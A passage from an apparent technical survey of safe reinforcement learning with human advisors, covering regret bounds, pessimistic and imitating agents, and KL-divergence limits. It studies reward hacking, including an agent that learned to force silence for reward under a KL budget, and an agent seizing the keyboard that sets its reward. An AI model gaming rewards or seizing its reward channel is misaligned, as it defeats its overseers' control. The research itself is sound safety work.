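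The problem has two parameters. The expected mitigation time $m$ is the average number of steps the best policy needs to reach a safe state. The leak rate $\delta$ is the probability, on each step in a dangerous state, that something arbitrary happens, possibly a catastrophe. The advisor may also make an arbitrary choice with probability $\delta$ on each such step.

Apart from these leaks, the advisor must avoid corrupt states, stay among the safe states after reaching them, and avoid any irreversible loss. It must also take the best policy's action with a probability above $\epsilon$. It may take any amount of time to reach a safe state. In safe states, no leaks are allowed and the advisor must be fully sane. Kosoy considers this fairly realistic because it means only that the agent can bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse, with most of the value preserved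 and no impending catastrophe. The arrangement could include the agent building successors and shutting itself down.

With $n=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the horizon, the regret is at most of order

$$\max(\delta n,\,1)\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/4}+m\delta .$$

In the interesting cases, catastrophes would strike many times within a horizon if they could repeat ($\delta n\gg1$), and the best policy reaches safety early ($m\ll n$). The bound then simplifies to $\delta\,m^{1/4}n^{3/4}$. The table sets $n$ to 100 million steps, $m$ to 16 and the unspecified constant to 1. (These figures and those in the rest of the section follow from Kosoy's formulas and definitions by direct calculation.)

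| Leak rate $\delta$ | Average wait for a catastrophe if nobody acts | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million steps | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million steps | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million steps | 2 (no guarantee) |

In the middle row, the best policy reaches safety with a risk of about 16 in 10 million. An advisor who needed 100 million steps to get there would survive about once in 22,000 attempts. Under the theorem, the agent falls between the two, with a loss of at most 20%.

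The 0.2 comes from the time the agent spends in danger. If we remove the catastrophe from the environment, the ordinary DRL argument gives a regret of about $(m/n)^{1/4}=0.02$. The agent may therefore waste up to 2% of the horizon, or 2 million steps, before it reaches safety. When we put the catastrophe back, each of these steps carries a risk of one in 10 million, which adds up to 0.2.

This also explains why a longer horizon weakens the guarantee when $\delta$ stays fixed. At 10 billion steps, the bound for the middle row is above 6 because the agent may spend far longer in danger. The guarantees in the earlier theorems improve with a longer horizon, but this one helps only if the leak rate falls quickly enough as the horizon grows.

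Ordinary regret doesn't measure delay in reaching safety, which complicates the proof. If dangerous states give as much reward as safe ones, an agent in the version without catastrophes loses nothing by staying in them. Kosoy therefore gives the agent two variants of every hypothesis. In one, reaching safety brings an imaginary reward of 1 on every later step. In the other, safe states give half their ordinary reward. Dangerous states give half their ordinary reward in both, so the agent can't tell the variants apart until it reaches safety. It has to do well under both, so it can't delay. When it reaches safety, it observes a real state with no bonus and rules out the imaginary variant.

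Kosoy illustrates the theorem with a secret code of binary digits. On each step, whoever is acting may add a digit or delete the last one, and the catastrophe may happen at any time. Adding another digit after the complete correct code ends the danger, but adding one after a complete wrong code causes the catastrophe. The advisor can recognize the correct code but doesn't know how to find it, so it types at random. When it reaches the correct code, it adds another digit with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise deletes one. When it reaches a wrong code, it almost always deletes a digit.

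With 30 digits, Kosoy's scaling gives a horizon of 729 million steps and a catastrophe every 24.3 million steps on average. There are about a billion possible codes, so an advisor who types at random needs on the order of a billion steps and is almost certain to fail. If the agent knows that the code is one of two, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, it can type one of them and delegate, retyping the last digit whenever the advisor deletes it. If the advisor hasn't confirmed after 50 attempts, the agent switches to the other code. This usually takes at most a few hundred steps, and the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. The theorem guarantees only a regret below about 0.43, again assuming a constant of 1.

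The agent's advantage depends on its short list of codes. Kosoy treats the number of hypotheses as fixed while the code grows longer, and an agent that started with all billion codes would have no useful guarantee. Kosoy also compares the example to Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose the actions their overseer would approve of most. In this comparison, each string of digits stands for a plan that the advisor can approve or reject.

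### Who has to know where corruption begins

In each of these theorems, the designer doesn't have to know which states are corrupt. Every hypothesis includes its own account of where the advisor becomes unreliable, and it is enough for one of these accounts to be correct. For the catastrophe theorem, the designer also has to describe what each hypothesis would look like without the catastrophe.

The advisor must avoid crossing the boundary, though it need not be able to describe it. Local sanity allows no crossings, and catastrophe mitigation allows only rare ones. The original DIRL theorem also requires the advisor to treat crossing the boundary as the worst possible outcome, while the improved version requires it to avoid each degree of corruption in proportion to the damage.

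The agent may never learn where the boundary is. After seeing the advisor enter room A, the robot knows that B has the broken sensor, but only because its two hypotheses leave no other possibility. If it had a third hypothesis, under which both sensors are accurate and the advisor prefers A, the robot would keep using A and never learn whether B's sensor is broken.

Another approach is to make an assumption about the reward signal. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, show that an agent can solve an environment with corrupted rewards if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky". Nobody has to know the boundary in advance, because the false rewards stand out from the rest. This would fail in the example of the two rooms, because a broken meter that reads 1 looks exactly like an accurate one that reads 1.

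Kosoy later called the sharp division between corrupt and uncorrupted states extremely simplified and suggested dropping it. In this proposal, every state has its own reward function, and when the agent reaches a state, it learns how that state's function rates the states the agent visited earlier. A regret bound would then mean that the agent's policy is close to an equilibrium among these reward functions. Kosoy sketched a version in which the advisor follows the current state's reward function, but did not prove a theorem for it.

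## Counterexamples that show when asking for help is not enough

The DRL theorem covers only environments with finitely many states. Kosoy expected the theory to extend well beyond these, but not to every environment. In November 2017, Kosoy gave a pair of environments in which an agent with a sane advisor cannot learn.

### An exam in an unknown subject

The two environments share three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. They work like an exam in one of two subjects: $a$ and $b$ are a day's study of each subject, and $c$ means sitting the exam. The agent earns nothing until it takes $c$. If it first does so after $\tau$ steps, then on each of the next $\tau$ steps it receives a reward of 1 with probability

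$$\frac{\text{number of times it took } a \text{ before } c}{\tau}$$

in the first environment. In the second environment, the number of times it took $b$ counts instead. After that the reward is 0 forever, and nothing the agent does after $c$ makes any difference.

In the first environment, the best plan is to take $a$ on every step and then $c$. Longer preparation brings a longer payoff but delays it. The value of the plan is about $\gamma^{\tau}-\gamma^{2\tau}$, which peaks at 1/4 when $\gamma^{\tau}=1/2$. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, that means taking $c$ after about 693 steps. (The figures for this example follow from Kosoy's definitions by direct calculation.)

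The advisor knows which environment it is in. It takes $c$ exactly when the best plan would, but until then it tosses a fair coin between $a$ and $b$. Kosoy's sketch of sanity for arbitrary environments allows this seemingly negligent behavior because one wasted day lowers the value by only about 0.00036, or roughly a third of a unit of reward. Under this sketch, the advisor must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability, and may take an action that loses $L$ with probability at most $e^{-\beta L}$, where $\beta$ grows with the horizon, but more slowly. With $\beta=100$, the advisor may pick the wrong subject up to 96% of the time, and it does so 50% of the time.

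The agent cannot find out which subject matters, because it sees no reward before $c$ and the advisor's coin tosses look the same in both environments. If it spends a share $f$ of its time on $a$, its value is at most $f/4$ in the first environment and $(1-f)/4$ in the second. So in at least one of them it gets no more than half of the optimum, however long the horizon.

Kosoy treats the two advisors as identical until somebody takes $c$, which is slightly too strong. An advisor who sees that the agent has studied the wrong subject will postpone the exam to make up for it, so the timing can reveal which environment the agent is in. But wasted days can only make the best date later, so neither advisor takes $c$ before step 693. The counterexample still works, because even if the agent learned its environment then, its value averaged over the two environments would be at most 0.172, compared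 with an optimum of 0.25.

This counterexample breaks the assumption of finitely many states. To predict the reward, a state would have to record how often the agent has taken $a$ and $b$, and these counts have no upper limit. Ending the study period at step 1,000 would make the number of states finite, but the whole game would then end by step 2,000 and hardly matter at a horizon of a million. In a finite MDP, a mistake either leads into a trap, which the advisor avoids, or reduces the reward by a limited amount, and the agent has time to learn from its rewards. Here each mistake does a tiny but permanent amount of harm, and the agent gets no feedback until it has made hundreds of them.

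A better advisor would solve the problem. The DIRL theorem covers arbitrary environments, but it rules out an advisor that chooses by flipping a fair coin, because the advisor's favourite action must be optimal. At a horizon of a million steps with $\beta=100{,}000$, a DIRL advisor must choose the right subject at least 50.9% of the time. The agent can detect this preference with 98% confidence after about 12,000 delegations, and it has about 693,000 steps before the exam. Kosoy also considered a condition forbidding small losses that are far off in time, but worried that it would be too stringent.

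### Cosmic rays and the demand for certainty

Michael Cohen raised a more general doubt about safety guarantees in a 2019 post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Suppose designers have built an agent that correctly interprets evidence about what humanity would want on reflection. The agent can learn almost any goal, depending on what it observes, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that every human is better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a positive probability that they will write that sequence, so nobody can claim that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

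If the harmful sequence requires 1,000 flipped bits and each flips independently with probability $10^{-15}$, the chance is $10^{-15{,}000}$. Cohen is happy to take a risk this small. The argument also no longer holds in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a low average that a competent learner can handle. Cohen therefore thinks the agent is still "asymptotically" safe, and asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger.

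Kosoy replied that DRL is safe "not just asymptotically". Its regret bound applies at a definite horizon and counts every loss from the first step. Another commenter objected to the post's title for a similar reason, arguing that cosmic rays don't rule out a bound on the chance that the agent is still far from optimal at time $T$, and that such a bound would be stronger than an asymptotic result.

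However, neither kind of bound guarantees safety with probability 1. A DRL agent may discard the true hypothesis, and in the three-action example the proof bounds the probability of this at 24% for a horizon of 1,000 steps. The model also excludes bit flips in the agent's memory, since the theorem assumes that the agent observes every state correctly and follows its algorithm exactly.

Kosoy's second point in the thread addresses Cohen's puzzle more directly. The conditions on the advisor could refer to the environment as the advisor believes it to be, and the agent would then be optimal by the advisor's beliefs. An advisor who knew about cosmic rays and thought the risk worth taking could consistently endorse an agent that took it. The agent would have to do as well as the advisor could hope for, which need not mean taking no risk. DIRL has a theorem of this kind, but for DRL it remains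 a proposal, because Kosoy would first have to extend the theory to environments that the agent observes only in part.

Kosoy also suggested a way to tolerate an advisor who slowly loses long-run value. The agent would look for the best policy among those that stay statistically close to the advisor's. For example, if no course of events is more than ten times as likely under the agent as under the advisor, a disaster with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance under the advisor has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance under the agent. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better part of what a trusted policy would do, are based on the same idea. Kosoy expected this approach to cover gradual corruption as well, but gave no proof in the thread.

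### Agents that must try everything

In the post, Cohen asks what a designer can hope to guarantee beyond asymptotic results. A year later, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed that asymptotic optimality, a well-known guarantee, is dangerous.

An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

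$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big)=0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, and both values count only rewards from step $t$ on. The standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it as soon as it does the best it can there. Sublinear regret is a much stricter standard, because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start.

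The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Then, for any event $E$, such as the destruction of the agent, with probability 1 either $E$ happens or it becomes inaccessible. $E$ stays accessible if a recognizable kind of situation recurs forever in which some fixed, computable plan of limited length would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon>0$.

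Suppose an asymptotically optimal robot is in a room with a red button and presses it only twice. A second environment is identical until the third press, which brings the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience fits both environments. In the second, it could get a value of 1 at any later step by pressing the button again, but the value it gets stays short of 1 because the true environment offers no such reward. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, and for any computable plan in place of a single press. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore presses the button infinitely often. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying it, it survives 100 presses 37% of the time and 1,000 presses about once in 23,000 attempts.

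Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose value approaches the optimum only on average over time. In this version, the dangerous opportunity has to come up on a positive share of all steps.

The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, which they call incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities, much as a patient loses some when a hospital takes away pens. That is an interpretation and not part of the theorem. The formal condition also holds if the world becomes safer, so that no plan keeps a fixed chance of causing destruction. An agent could survive forever in such a world without losing anything it needs.

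A Bayes-optimal agent can fall outside the theorem by giving up on some experiments. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 at first and 1 from some unknown step onwards. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action's reward never rises to 1, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action on the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has reason to explore early. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the reward will never rise. Another attempt then has an expected value below 0.46, and the agent stops trying. If the reward rises to 1 at step 1,000, the agent will get half the available reward from then on, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

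An advisor alone does not exempt the agent from the theorem, because delegation is just another action and the advisor can be part of a computable environment. An agent that must become optimal in every such environment still has to press the button infinitely often. Cohen concludes in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that the advisor helps only if the designer also accepts a weaker guarantee. Exploration isn't safe, so an agent should leave it to a person or another trusted party.

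Cohen and colleagues build an agent on this principle, called Mentee. It hands control to the advisor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and otherwise maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs. In the long run, the probability that it delegates goes to zero and its value is at least the advisor's. Like Kosoy's proofs, the proof relies on there being a limited amount of information to gain. The result covers every computable environment, but the agent may still destroy itself when it acts alone on a mistaken belief. The guarantee also compares Mentee with the advisor only from the situation Mentee has already reached. In the exam example, Mentee trivially matches its advisor once the payoff period is over, because every policy then earns 0.

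### Whether the DRL theorem allows traps

Cohen had earlier objected that the DRL theorem seemed to cover only ergodic MDPs, which would make the theorem irrelevant here. The objection concerns a step in Kosoy's October 2017 treatment of corrupt states that discards every state the agent cannot reach from the initial one. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only one state. It might, but the discarded states cannot affect the agent's gains or losses because the agent can never enter them, and any traps it can enter remain.

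The definition of a sane advisor would also make little sense if the theorem excluded traps. In an ergodic MDP, every state has the same long-run value because the agent can always reach the best part of the environment. Every action would then count as safe, so requiring the advisor to take only safe actions would exclude nothing, whereas in the case of the swapped actions it excludes only the fatal one.

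The objection is partly right, because a DRL agent that keeps the true hypothesis stays on courses of action that preserve long-run value. Even then, the environment need not be ergodic. For example, the agent may have to choose between two rooms whose doors lock behind it, and either choice is safe if both rooms are equally good.

Cohen also questioned a remark in the same post that standard regret bounds apply only to learning in episodes. This objection had merit, because Kosoy's 2019 paper mentions bounds without episodes for environments without traps.

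Cohen and colleagues later described Kosoy's agent as one that takes an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take that action there. Kosoy had already answered "Not quite" to this suggestion in the 2019 thread, because the agent can also learn from other states, as in the earlier 100 rooms example. If it had to see the advisor act in every state, the regret bound would grow with the number of states instead of the number of hypotheses.

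### How common the bad cases are

Each of these constructions proves that a guarantee needs some assumption. A merely sane advisor is not enough in every environment, and no agent can be sure of becoming optimal everywhere without taking risks that may destroy it. (A later result rules out another combination, for agents that cannot apply advice from one situation to a similar one.) Such a proof needs only one bad case, which may never occur in practice. The exam example requires an advisor with no preference between the right subject and the wrong one, and an environment that gives no feedback throughout the period of study. Real projects may come close to this, but the proof doesn't show how many do.

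In the thread under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy and a commenter disagreed about how often real decisions can be undone. To extend DRL beyond finite MDPs, Kosoy proposed assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. The commenter replied that in the real world getting back is "usually impossible". Kosoy answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately and give an approximate guarantee. Neither offered any data to support their claim.

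## Theorems on pessimistic agents and imitators that ask for help

Kosoy's theorems compare the agent with the best possible policy. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter kept the advisor but chose a lower standard, because their curiosity theorem shows what an agent risks by trying to become optimal in every environment. Their agents only have to do about as well as the advisor, which lets the theorems hold in almost any environment.

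### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that sees its reward and has a countable list of world-models. Each one is a possible account of how observations and rewards depend on the whole history. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and goes down the ranking until the models it has counted cover more than a share $\rho$ of the total. Among these models, $\mathcal M_t$, it looks for the policy with the best worst case:

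$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose a delivery robot's usual route has a value of 0.6 under every model. A shortcut has a value of 0.9 under two models, with probabilities of 90% and 8%, and 0 under a third, with a probability of 2%. An agent that maximizes expected value takes the shortcut, which is worth 0.88 on average. A pessimistic agent with $\rho=0.95$ also takes it, because the first two models cover 98% of the probability. With $\rho=0.99$, the agent also considers the third model and keeps to the usual route.

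Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so the advisor has to do the exploring. The agent also keeps a list of advisor-models, with a separate posterior over them. On each step it draws one world-model and one advisor-model at random and computes the value of letting that advisor act in that world from now on. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. For example, if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the sampled pair gives a value of 0.9, and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the agent asks for help 15% of the time.

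The theorems assume that the true environment and the true advisor are on the two lists, and that every reward the agent really receives is above some positive minimum. Then, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{\text{agent}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\text{advisor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\big)\ge 0,$$

and the probability of asking goes to zero. The proof is by contradiction. If the advisor kept promising more by some fixed margin, the agent would keep asking with at least some fixed probability. Its models would then come to predict correctly what follows the advisor's next 10 actions, or the next 1,000. The advisor's advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it worthless.

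Neither result gives a rate. The comparison also starts from the present situation, as it does with Mentee, so protection against ruin requires a separate theorem.

### Events without precedent

Take any event $E$ that has not happened yet, such as the opening of a dam's emergency gates. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\rho}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own. Here $\mu_E$ is a world-model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability.

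Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can lower the probability of $\mu_E$ relative to that of the true model. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, any plan that begins by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another plan or, if every plan looks equally bad, asks the advisor. This can go wrong only if misleading evidence temporarily makes the true model, and $\mu_E$ with it, look very improbable, and the formula bounds the chance of that.

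The designer doesn't need to know what $E$ is or be able to recognize it when it occurs. It is enough that the list contains every world-model a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and that a program can check for $E$ within similar limits.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true environment has a prior of one in a thousand and $\mu_E$ has a prior of one in a million. To keep the risk of a first-time $E$ below 1%, the agent has to consider models that cover all but one part in 100 million of its belief. With $\rho=0.99$ the formula gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a while first, so that the agent's probability for the true environment rises. If it reaches one half, the agent may ignore up to five parts in a million of its belief.

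They also argue informally that a pessimistic agent would outperform many people. An agent with $\rho=0.99$ would exploit any pattern that its observations make 99% certain, and people often miss such patterns. However, the safety theorem calls for a much higher $\rho$, and an agent that ignores only one part in 100 million of its belief will exploit far fewer patterns.

The theorem applies to any event that has not happened before, good or bad, so it covers the first cure for a disease as well as the first catastrophe. Once the advisor has opened the gates, the theorem no longer rules out the agent opening them again. A corollary gives a result similar to the check in DRL. By making the agent pessimistic enough, the designer can make the probability that it ever takes an action the advisor would never take as small as they like, provided that a program can recognize such actions within the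 limits.

Even so, the agent does not simply copy the advisor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the advisor tosses a fair coin, for an average of 0.75. An agent that alternated between heads and tails would also average 0.75, but whenever tails came next, the value of its future rewards would drop to 0.737 at $\gamma=0.9$. The agent's value cannot keep falling below the advisor's in the long run, so the agent must choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

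Pessimism might also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose operators type the reward on a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number somebody types, and in another it is the operators' satisfaction. An agent that maximizes expected value may want to seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects seizing the keyboard to bring the lower reward that the second model predicts. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and want a more rigorous one before anyone relies on it.

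Nobody could run the agent with a rich list of models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating it examines every possible future up to a planning horizon. For an accuracy of 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is 459 steps. With only two actions and two possible rewards, there are about $10^{276}$ futures to examine.

### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

An agent that only has to match the advisor could also ignore rewards and imitate the advisor. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies imitation in an environment that never resets. The goal is for events to unfold much as they would have if the advisor had acted the whole time.

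The imitator has a countable list of models of the advisor and ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a model if the model's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. Without asking, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the advisor for help with the remaining probability $\theta$.

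Suppose the advisor handles applications by approving them, rejecting them or referring them to a specialist, and the agent considers two equally likely models. (The example is not from the paper, but its figures follow from the paper's definitions.)

| | Approve | Reject | Refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Agent acts by itself | 50% | 30% | 0% | 80% |
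| Overall, if model 1 is true | 64% | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Overall, if model 2 is true | 60% | 38% | 2% | 100% |

The agent asks on the remaining 20% of steps, and only the answers count as evidence. An approval multiplies the odds of model 1 by 1.4, a rejection multiplies them by 0.75, and a single referral rules model 1 out. Let $\alpha$ be 0.01. If model 1 is true, the probability of model 2 drops below 1% after about 32 answers, spread over about 160 steps, and the agent then stops asking. If model 2 is true, in just under 1% of runs the agent wrongly drops it and never refers an application again.

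In general, if the true advisor $\pi^d$ is on the list, the true model always stays among those the agent takes seriously with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior. That allows an error rate of 2% in the example. The number of questions is limited by

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\Big).$$

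The agent may ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The bound is very loose. In the example with model 1, the sum is about 1.3, and $s$ is 180 million.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agency in which the advisor chooses restaurants for three fussy clients and the imitator considers about half a million models of the advisor. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in 20 runs. The models were simple and included the correct one, so the trial mainly shows how far the number of questions can fall below the bound.

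The safety result starts from the fact that, while the true model stays on the shortlist, the agent takes any action with at most $1+\theta$ times the advisor's probability. In the table, model 1 rejects 30% of applications and the agent rejects 36%, exactly 1.2 times as many. Suppose an advisor takes a fatal action with probability at most one in a billion in every situation. The agent then takes it with probability at most two in a billion, so the total risk over a million steps is at most 0.2% for the agent and 0.1% for the advisor.

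For events that depend on a long series of actions, these factors multiply. Let $p$ be the probability of a bad event within $t$ steps if the advisor acts throughout, and $q$ its probability under the imitator while the true model remains on the shortlist. The proof gives

$$q\;\le\;p\,\exp\!\Big[\big(t^2s/q\big)^{1/3}\Big],$$

and the published theorem solves this for a bound on $q$. It requires a "fair" environment and advisor, whose responses don't depend on who chose an action. As $p$ goes to zero, so does $q$, but extremely slowly. With the example's value of $s$ and 1,000 steps, the theorem keeps $q$ below 1% only if $p$ is below about $10^{-113{,}000}$. The one-step inequality is much more useful in practice.

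### Very rare traps in DRL

In an online discussion of the imitator, Cohen presented asking for help when hypotheses disagree as a way to avoid acting on predictions corrupted by a malign hypothesis, meaning one that predicts well until it can do harm. Kosoy replied that this is "exactly the method" of DRL and also of DIRL, which Kosoy described as essentially imitation learning plus denoising.

Cohen then asked about a trap that the advisor enters with probability $10^{-9}$. It seemed that nothing in DRL would limit the agent's probability of entering it. Kosoy agreed, because the DRL theorem requires the advisor's probability to be exactly zero. If a fatal action passes the check, a DRL agent may take it every time, while the imitator would take it as rarely as the advisor does.

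Kosoy added that the theorem extends easily to an advisor whose fatal errors are much rarer than its optimal actions. The 1% cutoff in the three-action example relied on this gap. To get the best regret bound, the designer must know both rates. Cohen preferred a guarantee on the ratio between the agent's risk and the advisor's, because the designer then doesn't have to guess how dangerous each trap is, and there may be countless traps. Choosing the imitator's $\alpha$ requires only a guess about the prior of the true model.

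Kosoy traced the difference to the two aims. A DRL agent has to do better than the advisor, which requires stronger assumptions than copying the advisor does. DIRL does connect the agent's risk to the advisor's, though not as a ratio. The probability that the advisor takes a fatal action is at most roughly $e^{-\beta}$ on any one step, and the probability that the agent does so is at most roughly $n^{2/3}/\beta$ over a horizon of $n$ steps. If $n$ and $\beta$ are both a million, the agent's bound is roughly 1%, while the advisor's is smaller than one in $10^{400{,}000}$.

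### Staying close to a model of the advisor

An agent might earn more than its advisor and still be safe if it stays statistically close to the advisor's policy, as Kosoy suggested for DRL in 2019. Developers of language models use a version of this idea. They train a model to predict human text and then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for departing from the original predictions. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

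$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\xi(\text{actions})}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\xi$ the original one. Its unit is the nat. If the new policy always does something that the original did once in 22,000 cases, the divergence is 10 nats.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024; published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) shows that this protection can fail when $\xi$ is only a learned imitation of the people the designer trusts. Suppose these people never send a certain email, and the imitation sends it 1% of the time. The imitation is excellent by the usual training measure, because the divergence from the people to the imitation is only 0.01 nats. But an agent identical to the imitation has zero divergence from the imitation and infinite divergence from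 the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the advisor and halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. For every program that models the advisor, a slightly longer one, with $\Delta$ extra bits, makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so the imitator assigns at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to the reward-maximizing behaviour. After $E$, the agent can behave that way for the rest of its life with a total penalty of at most $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, even if the advisor would never do so.

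The pessimistic agent is safe because of almost the same construction, a model that agrees with the truth until $E$ and then departs from it. Such a model can rule out an action under a worst-case rule, but in an average over models it gives the action some probability, which an optimizer can exploit.

More data hardly helps, because $\Delta$ depends on the complexity of $E$, not on how long the advisor was observed. The simplest event that has yet to occur becomes more complex as data accumulates, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The size of the budget matters more. A budget of 20 nats covers only about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, and the addition has to describe $E$, the reward and a search for good actions. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about generous lifetime budgets, but doesn't show that very tight ones fail.

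The experiment tests tight budgets on a real language model. Cohen and colleagues had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an openly available language model, played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on a second model's rating of how positive the reply was. Mixtral was also the original policy, and the agent's design prevented it from exceeding a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

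With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent paid most of the cost in its first few turns. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more rewards. With 10 nats, it moved in the same direction but couldn't make silence reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

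| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the original | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent with a budget of 10 nats was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. When they made conversations longer without raising the budget, empty turns became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word.

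The experiment used seven training runs in one artificial task, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned too little. It confirms that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour with little KL divergence from the original imitator. The result does not confirm another step in the argument, that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

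Their remedy is to measure closeness to the cautious imitator from 2021, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model on its shortlist gives it. Cohen and colleagues sum up the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the applications example, the average of the two models refers 5% of applications, so an agent that is certain to refer the next one uses only 3 nats. The lower of the two models' probabilities is zero, so no finite budget measured from the cautious imitator allows that referral. While the true model is on the shortlist, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the advisor does, so a budget measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the advisor.

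The agent must then be free to ask for help, because every action may exceed the budget when the models disagree. Nobody has tested this remedy, since no practical method approximates the cautious imitator. A group of separately trained models might serve as the shortlist, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

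### How the guarantees compare with DRL

| | DRL | Pessimistic agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best policy from the start | Advisor, from the present situation | Advisor's behaviour |
| Environment | Finite MDP | Any on a countable list | Any |
| Advisor | Never fatal, sometimes optimal | Any on a countable list | Any on a countable list |
| Guarantee | Regret bound at a fixed horizon | Value in the limit, and a bound on first-time events | Bounds on questions and on unlikely events |
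| Computation | Feasible for a few small MDPs | Out of reach for rich lists | Computable for some lists, but out of reach for rich ones |
| Regret in the three-action example, horizon of 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The last row returns to the agent that can stay in a middling state or look for a better one, with an advisor who takes the right action 10% of the time. The new figures follow from the definitions, with $\rho=0.95$ and a margin uniform between 0 and 2. The DRL agent delegates on every step until it sees the right action. The pessimistic agent at first stays in the middling state, which is worth 0.5. The advisor's policy is worth only 0.55, so the agent asks for help on 1.25% of steps and needs 800 steps on average to see the right action. With a horizon of a million steps, the pessimistic agent's regret falls to 0.0004. The imitator's regret stays at 0.45 however long it runs,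 because imitating this advisor means taking the right action only 10% of the time.

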